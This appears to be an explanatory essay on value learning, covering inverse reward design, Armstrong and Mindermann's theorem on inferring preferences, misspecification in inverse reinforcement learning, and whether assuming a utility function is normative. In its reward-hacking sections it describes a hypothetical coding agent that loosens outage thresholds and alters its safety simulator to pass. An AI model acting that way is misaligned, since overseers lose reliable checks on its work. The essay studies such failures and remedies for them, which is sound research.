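A robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava, because an expected reward of −3 is higher than one of −6. With linear rewards, the expected reward depends only on the average weight, so the robot does exactly what it would have done if it had been certain that lava was harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added risk-averse planning so that the robot's uncertainty would affect its choice of path. The robot samples candidate weights from its posterior distribution and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Here the worst case is −8 for the straight route and −6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

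### Lavaland

They tested the combination in 2017 on a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava square and compared it with the fraction for a robot that took the proxy literally.

The simplest condition tested for side effects, meaning harm that the designer forgot to penalise. The robot had a feature that identified lava, but lava never appeared in training. Another condition modelled reward hacking, in which a machine scores highly on the proxy in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every square in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal robot could head for a false target. Inverse reward design gives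 equal probability to rewards that rely on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In both conditions, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one.

The third setting was harder because the robot had no lava feature. Each terrain produced its own distribution of 50 raw sensor readings, and the simulated designer's proxy did not account for lava. When the proxy was a linear function of the raw readings, fitted to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, inverse reward design did about as well as in the simpler conditions. Both it and the literal robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target, and inverse reward design then had to infer both a reward that explained the behaviour and the right uncertainty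 about it.

The experiments show that the method can avoid a danger the designer forgot, but not how well the robot did its job. The measure counts only lava, so a robot that never left its starting square would have got a perfect score. The experiments also didn't test the method on rewards written by independent designers. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, and chose the terrain rewards themselves in the condition without a lava feature.

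### What the robot's beliefs leave open

Instead of planning for the worst case, a careful robot could subtract some multiple *k* of the standard deviation from each route's average reward. In the example, the standard deviation of the lava weight is about 4.1, so the robot goes round if *k* is above roughly 0.74 and drives through if *k* is lower. The three probabilities of one third don't determine *k*.

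*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case for a machine that learns from demonstrations. The machine has fairly precise estimates of the reward for every tile on a grid except one. Before any demonstrations, that tile's reward has an estimated mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. If the machine plans on the mean reward, it goes through the uncertain tile, because that route has a value of 8.0 and going round has a value of 5.2. If it plans on the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of going through drops to 2.7 and it goes round.

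Even the worst-case robot's choice depends on which candidate weights the programmer includes. If the way round took nine squares of dirt, it would score −9, and the robot would drive through the lava, which scores −8 at worst. If the programmer added a candidate weight of −50 for lava, however improbable, the robot would go round.

Too much caution can also make an agent perform worse. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares ordinary Bayesian agents with one that does not assign a probability to whether its world is safe or risky. This protects that agent when the Bayesian agents start with a badly wrong probability, but in a fairly safe world its regret is substantially higher than theirs. These agents are uncertain about the world rather than the reward, but a robot that always avoids unknown terrain faces the same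 trade-off.

In Lavaland, the planner could also take the worst case either over a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one candidate reward gives lava −5 and mud +5, and the other gives lava +5 and mud −5. A path that crosses one square of each is worth 0 under either candidate, but −10 if the planner uses the worst candidate at each square. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more robust, probably because a small sample of candidates rarely includes one that is pessimistic about every terrain at once. But in this example, it makes the robot guard against a person who hates both lava and mud, which neither candidate describes.

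The choice of reference point is a subtler problem. As with any utility function, the zero of a reward function is arbitrary. Moving it doesn't affect a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can reverse the choice of a robot that plans for the worst case. If the way round is the zero, the straight route is worth −2, 3 or 8 under the three lava weights. The worst of these is −2, which is below zero, so the robot goes round. If the straight route is the zero, the way round is worth 2, −3 or −8. The worst is now −8, so the robot drives through the lava, although its beliefs and decision rule are the same.

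Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the initial state a reward of zero, so the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. The second uses the average features from training, so the robot falls back on the kind of path it would have taken in training. The third compares each path with the others available under the same candidate reward, which roughly controls for how much reward the map offers.

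The robot's behaviour differed substantially between the planning options, and the training average worked best. The researchers think this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They had compared the options on the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions before running the full experiment, so the main results for those conditions come from settings already known to work well on them.

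When a machine doesn't know what its designer wants, we could say it should stay put, carry on as before, or do well relative to the alternatives. Ana's proxy is no evidence for any of these, so somebody else has to choose, and that choice is a normative assumption.

*Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges other limits. A cautious robot avoids unknown good things as well as bad ones. If the lava in the example had been a pot of gold worth +5, going round it would have left Ana 8 points worse off. The paper uses only linear rewards, and the method can't be expected to work unless some candidate is close to the true reward. The model also treats the designer's errors as independent, so it can't represent a designer who makes the same mistake every time.

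### Asking the designer for more

If one proxy reward leaves too much uncertainty about what the designer wants, the machine can ask for others. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) broke the design of a reward into a series of questions. In their example, a designer tunes a flight-booking assistant until it picks the right flight from a training list, and never notices that she forgot to penalise night flights. Her finished reward reveals only which flight on the list is best. The system therefore asks her to choose between two worse rewards, one that would book a $6 night flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the system infers that she would pay more to avoid flying at night.

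Asking the designer about second-best options can provide far more information than asking only for the best one. With ten candidate rewards and a perfectly rational designer, there are ten possible answers to which is best, but 10!, or 3,628,800, possible rankings. In simulations, small randomly chosen questions led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. However, the simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the system assumed, and no real designers took part. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that their method still can't infer the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, such as lava when that environment contains only dirt and grass.

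Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment instead of one that has to work in all of them. The machine treats each proxy as independent evidence about one true reward and multiplies the probabilities. Thirty people tested this method on grid worlds, and another 60 tested it on a simulated robot arm. On average they took 51.4% less time than with a single joint reward, and the results had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The benefit was clearest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features.

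The grid-world study also offers some evidence for inverse reward design. When people wrote a single joint reward, treating it as evidence of the intended reward gave lower regret than following it literally. But Ratner and colleagues showed participants a path generated from a hidden reward function and asked them to write rewards that would reproduce it, so the participants were never unsure what they wanted. The method makes rewards easier to write, but it plans on the average inferred reward, so the robot in the earlier example would still go through the lava.

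### When the proxy fails in training too

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the environment it was written for, but often it doesn't. A designer who wants traffic to flow might reward the average speed of cars, and a machine might raise that average by blocking motorway on-ramps. If she never checked how the machine behaved, inverse reward design would treat the blocked ramps as evidence that she wanted them blocked.

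Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) propose a different method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, partly because the assumption fails in all their test environments. Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction. The machine trains on the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of an existing policy, used as a reference. If the person and the proxy rank a pair of behaviours differently, the method favours lowering the reward of the one she rejected, on the view that most bad proxies set rewards too high. It is designed to leave the reward unchanged when the rankings already agree. The method matched or beat the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking tests and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a simulated person who chose according to a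 true reward, with some noise.

Other researchers keep the proxy and limit how far a machine can exploit it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening the machine's learning wherever the gap between the proxy and the true reward is likely to be large. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the two rewards have a correlation of *r* in the situations a reference policy visits. They then train the machine to do as well as it can under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. In five test environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that only penalised departures from the reference policy.

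Lava is still a problem for this approach because the correlation places no limit on how bad a state could be if the reference policy never enters it. Liu and colleagues prove their guarantee only for policies that stay where the reference policy goes. Developers must also choose *r*, because the proxy alone doesn't determine the right value, as with *k* in the earlier example. The penalty for straying from the reference policy has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy, which is about 0.48 when *r* is 0.9 and 1.73 when it is 0.5.

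### How much would a safe reward have to contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a machine far more capable than the robot in Lavaland. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which an incompetent agent would be unlikely to manage.

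They measure the proxy by how many bits of information it carries about the true reward, and prove a lower bound on the number needed for safety:

bits ≥ D / p

Here *p* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes this highest. D compares a safety threshold *v* with a baseline *b*, which is roughly the true reward to expect from an agent pursuing an arbitrary objective:

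D = v × log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

If *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive size by assuming that safe outcomes are vastly rarer. An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of everything it will observe, so specifying a single safe one might take terabytes, and the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them because most will turn out to be unattainable. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on these figures, which are illustrations and not measurements.

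The bound also depends on the assumption that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Under this assumption, telling the agent that a blackout on Monday is bad would teach it nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. In a second theorem, outcomes in the same category share a reward, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays large. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable. This is plausible for narrow categories but not for one as broad as "the grid keeps running", which a capable agent could bring about in almost any environment. With *p* close to 1, the bound would shrink to little more than D.

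A machine can't get more information about the true reward from a written reward than the designer put into it. Under the theorem's assumptions, the bound therefore still applies to a machine that uses inverse reward design to infer an average reward once and then maximises it. The theorem doesn't cover worst-case planning, because a machine that plans this way isn't maximising a single fixed reward.

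Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to limit the machine's capabilities. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy carrying very little information can be useful if the machine stays close enough to a harmless default policy, though staying close also limits how much good it can do. The other is to keep updating the reward while the machine works, using feedback and asking the designer questions. Ana could then tell the robot about lava when it first came across some, but Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

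## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person wants?

Assistance games and inverse reward design both need a rationality model before they can learn anything, and in the coffee example the observer assumed one. It would be better if a machine could also learn the rationality model from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do this without a further assumption.

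### Two unknowns and one observation

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the joint product of a person's reward function R and a rationality model p, which contains all her skill, biases and blunders. The result is her policy π:

p(R) = π

The machine observes only π. Inferring what the person wants from π is like trying to work out the first of two numbers when you know only that they multiply to 12. The first could be any number except zero, because there is always a second number that gives the right product.

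Their first theorem shows that for every policy π and every reward function, some rationality model produces π from that reward function. The proof uses the model that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also shows that for any rationality model that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Ana's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Watching Ana for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if the machine knows her policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations she will never meet. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell noticed is milder. If Ana always chose optimally, a machine could remove the harmful part of it by watching her in enough different environments.

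### Three explanations that fit perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three absurd combinations that fit Ana's behaviour. In one, her reward function is zero everywhere, so she wants nothing, but her rationality model still produces her usual behaviour.

In another, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 point for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and under her rationality model she takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If she puts salt in her coffee by mistake, this account implies that she wanted salty coffee.

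The last is the reverse. Her reward function gives −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her rationality model picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so she always does what she least wants to do.

All three predict Ana's behaviour perfectly, but a machine that tried to help her would act differently under each. If she wants nothing, it has no reason to do anything for her. If she wants whatever she does, it should make sure she keeps salting her coffee. If she hates whatever she does, it should try to stop her from doing any of it.

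### A chooser who reliably errs

The same trick works on a sensible explanation. If we reverse the reward function, and also reverse the rationality model so that the person is assumed to pursue the opposite of her reward function, the two reversals cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. For example, if Ana pursues what she wants fairly competently, her behaviour fits equally well with her wanting the opposite and thwarting herself just as competently.

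In the coffee example, with β at 1, three coffees made the observer about 95% sure that Ana likes coffee better than tea. With β at −1, Ana is more likely to choose what she likes less. The probability that she orders coffee is now 27% if she likes it better and 73% if she likes it less, so each coffee divides the odds that she likes it better by e instead of multiplying them by e. After three coffees those odds are about 1 to 20, and the observer is only about 5% sure that she likes coffee better.

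He might try to infer the sign of β from her orders as well. Suppose he thinks there is a 99% chance that β is 1 and a 1% chance that it is −1, and still starts out considering the two tastes equally probable. After three coffees he is about 94% sure that Ana likes coffee better. Further coffees bring him closer to 99% but never past it. His probability that she is a sensible chooser stays at 99%, because a sensible coffee lover and a self-defeating tea lover order coffee equally often. If he had started with a 50% chance for each sign of β, he would never learn anything about her tastes from her orders.

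The observer has to assume that people don't generally pursue the opposite of what they want. Nobody seriously disputes this, but he can't have learned it from watching Ana. If she also steps out of the way of cars, the reversed explanation is that she wants to be run over and keeps failing.

### Does Occam's razor help?

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. They usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference isn't enough for a machine to infer what a person wants from their behaviour.

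They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose that the simplest explanation of Ana's behaviour takes a million bits. An extra instruction of, say, 100 bits applies its rationality model to its reward function, which gives her policy. Another 100 bits or so can turn that policy into any of the three absurd explanations, using a short instruction such as "Give 1 point for whatever the policy does". Each absurd explanation is therefore at most about 200 bits longer than the simplest one.

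This leaves open how long the sensible explanation is. If the shortest program for Ana's behaviour stored her wants and calculated how to satisfy them, the sensible explanation could be as short as any. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer, but they present this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. A sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as an error has to specify how much of each price was due to the error. The absurd explanations don't need these details because they treat all of a person's actions alike.

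The sign-reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally long, and a preference for short programs does very little to help the machine choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann claim their results only for "reasonable" computer languages, ones that can express basic operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. They need this restriction because a program's length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. How to define a reasonable language in general is an old open problem. The restriction matters for the proof, but a specially designed language would give a machine little practical help, because its designer would already need to know the sensible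 explanation.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Another suggestion is to require the reward function and the rationality model to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three absurd explanations, but it could still allow combinations of them, such as one that treats Ana as indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly greedy in the rest.

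### How badly could the machine do?

A machine that can't identify the reward function might still look for a policy that is tolerable under every candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that this can achieve little. For any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret, or lost reward, is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

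Suppose the machine must bring Ana either coffee or tea, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The greatest possible regret is 2, when it brings a drink worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If it always brings coffee, its regret is 0 if coffee is worth 1 to her and tea −1, but 2 if those values are reversed. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, half the maximum.

It can't do better because of the reversed reward function. For any policy, the regret under a reward function and the regret under its reverse add up to the difference between the best and worst possible results, which is 2 here, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. This is a worst-case bound, not an estimate of the regret to expect from a machine with sensible assumptions about people. But a machine with no such assumptions can't guarantee regret below 1 by being cautious.

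### How close is this to Hume's point?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as "an instance of the well-known is-ought problem from metaethics". They argue that inferring a person's reward function (the "ought") from her behaviour (the "is") requires a normative assumption about her reward function or her rationality.

The comparison with the is-ought gap is looser than it sounds. "Ana wants coffee" is a claim about Ana that seems to be true or false in much the same way as "Ana has a headache". The theorem shows that her behaviour doesn't settle whether it is true. If two diseases produced identical symptoms, a doctor couldn't tell them apart by the symptoms, but a blood test might distinguish them, and the diagnosis wouldn't be a value judgement. The theorem leaves open whether facts other than behaviour could settle what Ana wants. Even if they did, there would still be an is-ought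 gap between what she wants and what a machine ought to do.

One part of the problem does come closer to Hume's. A rationality model separates what a person was aiming at from where she went wrong. Suppose Ana is trying to give up caffeine and orders a coffee. Calling the order a lapse rather than a change of mind means counting her resolution, not her craving, as what she really wants. If we knew everything about her psychology and still disagreed, it would be about which of her inclinations should count. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on such judgements themselves, since by a "reasonable" explanation they mean one compatible with human judgements about rationality.

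The theorem proves that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to reveal what a person wants, so the machine needs another premise. It doesn't prove that this premise must be about values, because a fact about how brains work might be enough. The relocation argument is about the assumption that there is a utility function to find, so it needs more support than this theorem provides.

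### Predicting people and improving on them

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the difficulty informally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to extract from this table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

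Asking Ana what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour, and the table already includes her answer to every question anyone could ask. If she says "I prefer coffee", the reversed explanation is that she prefers tea and reliably misreports her tastes. Speech becomes good evidence once the machine assumes that people mostly know what they want and mostly say so, which is a modest assumption but can't be derived from the table.

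Christiano also explains why ordinary machine learning doesn't help. Developers usually improve a model of a person by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model only allows a machine to copy her. To do better than she does, the machine needs what Christiano calls "the main affair", an error model that identifies the parts of her behaviour to discard.

For narrow tasks such as driving, he thinks a simple error model is good enough, because people are roughly rational at them. He doubts it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might provide a better model, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question isn't well defined. The most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising might be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants an assistant to pursue for them.

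### What people already agree on

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. If Ben walks into a glass door, everyone assumes that he did it by mistake. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and hope that a small set of such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

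*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, builds one such assumption into a system that infers goals from actions. The researchers start from the observation that people can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it. Their system models a person as someone who plans with limited effort, acts on the plan and then plans again, so it can attribute a wasted step to limited planning rather than to a desire to waste it.

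Armstrong and Mindermann list several limits to this agreement. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's choices between gambles. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change how people report their own values. The machine therefore can't simply adopt Ana's own view of when she is being irrational, because her view may depend on who asked her and how.

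Evidence from inside a person's head could help where behaviour and opinion don't settle what the person wants. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and loses only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both reward functions, although they are exact opposites in this hand.

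If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half. The two programs choose the same action here, but we could identify each one's goal from its code. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of evidence, because it considers only the final policy. However, the method works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. A brain has no labels, so a scientist would first have to establish what its parts represent.

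### Learning someone's biases from goals we know

If a person's goals in some tasks are known, a machine can identify her errors in those tasks and allow for the same errors in others. In the coffee example, an observer who already knows that Ana prefers coffee can learn the sign of β from a few orders, then use it to infer whether she prefers cake to fruit.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that assumes noisy rationality can't tell that she underestimated the work. One that assumes the wrong bias, such as that she overvalues short-term pleasures, may do worse. It might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

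The researchers simulated twelve demonstrators moving around small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident. Half of the twelve also chose their actions with some randomness. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned and inferred a reward function. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by following that inferred function.

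| How the algorithm got its rationality model | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the reward, starting from near-perfect rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the reward, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating the theorem. With no starting assumption about rationality, the algorithm inferred almost nothing useful about the reward, yet it predicted behaviour better than the other versions. For the demonstrator who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves on new maps, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from near-perfect rationality. Its score for inferred reward was 2.6% for every demonstrator, as one would expect if the network had learned to predict moves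 while largely ignoring the reward, as in the explanation on which Ana wants nothing.

Learning the biases reduced the reward recovered, because the neural network planned only approximately. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the reward, but the network trained on known rewards recovered only 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But when the same demonstrator chose noisily, the exact model recovered only 8.7%, while the network recovered 91.4%.

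The method was tested only on simulations, and it needs two assumptions that are harder to justify for people. Somebody has to know the person's goal in the training tasks, and the person has to plan the same way in the new tasks. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, because people may well have different biases for different tasks. Ana, for example, might be very good at judging coffee but very bad at estimating how long a report will take.

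### When the rationality model is nearly right

In practice, a developer will probably choose a rationality model that is roughly right and hope that the errors don't matter much. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless given unlimited data. If the machine assumes perfect rationality, none are. If it assumes noisy rationality, it still finds the best policy as long as, in each situation, the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. Her choice probabilities can otherwise differ from the model in any way.

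This assumption about rationality is about as weak as a useful one could be, and it excludes the reversed chooser. It also excludes Ana if she breaks her resolution about caffeine most mornings, and the machine will then infer that she wants coffee.

A machine often needs to rank policies rather than just find the best one, because the best may be unavailable. Under noisy rationality, the only kind of error that leaves the whole ranking correct is a wrong positive value of β, which just rescales the inferred reward. This limits what a developer can gain by fitting β to a person, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proposes for people with biases such as short-sightedness. A better value of β changes how much the machine learns from a few choices, but it can't change the ranking inferred with unlimited data.

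Other small errors can do much more damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the machine is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions change the world, the reward it infers is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one.

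For example, suppose each visit to the café lasts exactly one minute, and a reward function gives Ana an extra 900 points when she enters and takes away 1,000 when she leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the penalty is worth −900 when she enters, so it cancels the bonus and the two don't affect her behaviour. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.9 therefore can't rule them out. If her factor is really 0.89, the penalty is worth only −890, and every visit gains her an extra 10 points, as much as the coffee itself. If the bonus and penalty were ten times larger, every visit would gain her an extra 100.

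Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely. But few people would accept the 900 points as an account of what Ana wants, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the machine considers only a restricted set of reward functions. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that large errors are typical. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong rationality models led to large errors, but better models reduced them.

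A bias can even be useful if the machine knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person must risk falling into a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward she values more, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers.

Even a correct rationality model leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless while the machine stays in the environment where it learned, but the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be right in a new one. The invisible 900 points would do no harm as long as every visit to the café lasted a minute and the discount factor stayed at 0.9. But if Ana were locked inside the café, she would keep the 900 points and never lose the 1,000, so a machine that had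 inferred this reward would have a reason to lock her in.

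## Is it a value judgement to assume that a utility function exists?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine cannot infer what a person wants from her behaviour without some further premise. Assistance games start from the premise that she has a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that this premise is a value judgement, and that assuming it "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". The paper is a single-author preprint, mostly about other methods, but it states this objection to assistance games, the relocation argument, unusually directly.

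### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. No set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be. Reaching such a conclusion takes a normative premise, which further facts can't supply.
2. Machines learn from records of choices, rankings and corrections, and these are facts about what people did.
3. So the records alone can't establish what a machine ought to do.
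4. An assistance game avoids this difficulty by assuming that the person has a utility function and using the records only to estimate which one.
5. To assume that a utility function can capture human values is already to take a normative position.
6. So the assistance game has moved the is-ought gap into its own assumptions and hasn't crossed it.

To support the claim about records, Spizzirri lists what might lie behind a single choice. If Ana picks one of two draft emails, the record is the same whether she is acting on a deep conviction or a passing whim, conforming to what others would pick, misreading the drafts, or trying to influence what the machine writes next time.

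An assistance game makes the machine uncertain about the person's utility function, which Spizzirri counts as a real improvement. But he points out that the machine can be uncertain about which utility function she has without doubting that she has one. The observer in the coffee example considered two hypotheses about Ana's tastes. If he added a thousand more, each would still give both drinks a number. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over infinitely many functions, each of which also gives every option a number.

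Under all of these hypotheses, Ana ranks the two drinks, so the observer gives zero probability to her having no ranking. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so no evidence could lead him to conclude that she has none. If she hesitates every morning and orders coffee about half the time, he will conclude that she likes the drinks almost equally or that she chooses carelessly. Spizzirri is right about this, and it follows from the mathematics alone.

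The argument depends most on its fifth step, where "human values" is ambiguous. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, distinguish what people value, which we can study by observing them, from ethical principles, which we can't establish that way. The assumption that human values form a utility function is a descriptive claim about Ana if "human values" means what she values, and a normative claim if it means what is worth promoting.

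The descriptive claim that Ana has a utility function doesn't commit anyone to helping her. A café owner might accept it, estimate the function from her orders, and use it to charge her as much as she will pay. An assistance game starts from the same assumption and adds a rule that the machine's score is her reward. That rule is the clearest normative premise in the game, and it doesn't appear in Spizzirri's fifth step.

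The two premises interact, though. Suppose Ana has no ranking between a career and a friendship. The café owner's model of her is then slightly wrong, which may cost him some money. But a machine that acts for her will choose between them using a ranking she doesn't have, so its designer has made part of the decision for her.

### Earlier versions

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker had been making a similar argument since *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that on a crowded street in New York, it would have learned to jostle people. The wheelchair learned good manners because the pedestrians around it had them, and it couldn't have worked out from observation alone which pedestrians to learn from.

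In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) also consider adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values". They accept that this makes the inference valid, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would cheat too. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another. Finally, they argue that the original problem returns "at a deeper level", because we can now ask what facts justify the new premise. This is in effect the relocation argument, although they apply it to learning from behaviour in general and not to the assumption of a utility function.

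The examples given for this objection mostly involve machines that imitate people, but a machine in an assistance game is meant to help them. If Ben pads his expense claims, an imitating machine might learn to pad its own, while a machine in an assistance game would help Ben pad his. The objection therefore still applies, but to a different premise: that a machine ought to help people get what they want.

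Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question another normative premise, that a rational agent maximises expected utility. They argue that someone can be rational without satisfying the axioms. This bears on a common reply to evidence that real people violate the axioms, which is that θ represents what Ana would want if she were fully rational. That reply treats the axioms as a standard that Ana ought to meet, so anyone who gives it has to argue for that standard.

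### What an assistance game assumes

An assistance game makes other assumptions besides the existence of a human utility function. Some are claims about people, some are mathematical conveniences, and some are judgements about what the machine should do.

| Assumption | What it means for Ana | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Real-valued reward | Every outcome has a number, so she can rank any two | Empirical, but normative if the machine acts on a ranking she lacks |
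| Summing with a discount | The value of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, and later ones may count for less | Technical, but normative if the machine discounts her future more than she does |
| Identical payoffs | The machine's score is her reward | Normative |
| Prior | She and the machine both know how probable each θ was at the start | Empirical if it comes from data about people, otherwise technical |
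| Rationality model | Her actions depend on her wants in a known way | Empirical, but normative where it decides which of her inclinations count as mistakes |
| Fixed θ | Her wants don't change during the game | Empirical |
| One human | Nobody else's reward counts | Technical in a toy problem, normative when the machine affects other people |

Summing rewards limits what Ana can care about. She might end two afternoons at her desk drinking coffee, having kept a promise to Ben on only one of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a reward based only on the current state and action can't easily express the wish to keep a promise. A programmer can fix this by including the promise in the state, if he realises that promises matter to her.

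The discount can do more damage. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a benefit a year away counts for less than 3% of what it would today. If Ana cares about next year as much as about today, a machine that discounts at this rate will neglect most of what she wants for next year.

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. For example, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change between rounds, but every θ in their game still gives each pair of actions a reward between 0 and 1. Real-valued rewards and identical payoffs are much harder to give up, because the machine would have nothing to maximise without real-valued rewards and no reason to maximise them for Ana without identical payoffs.

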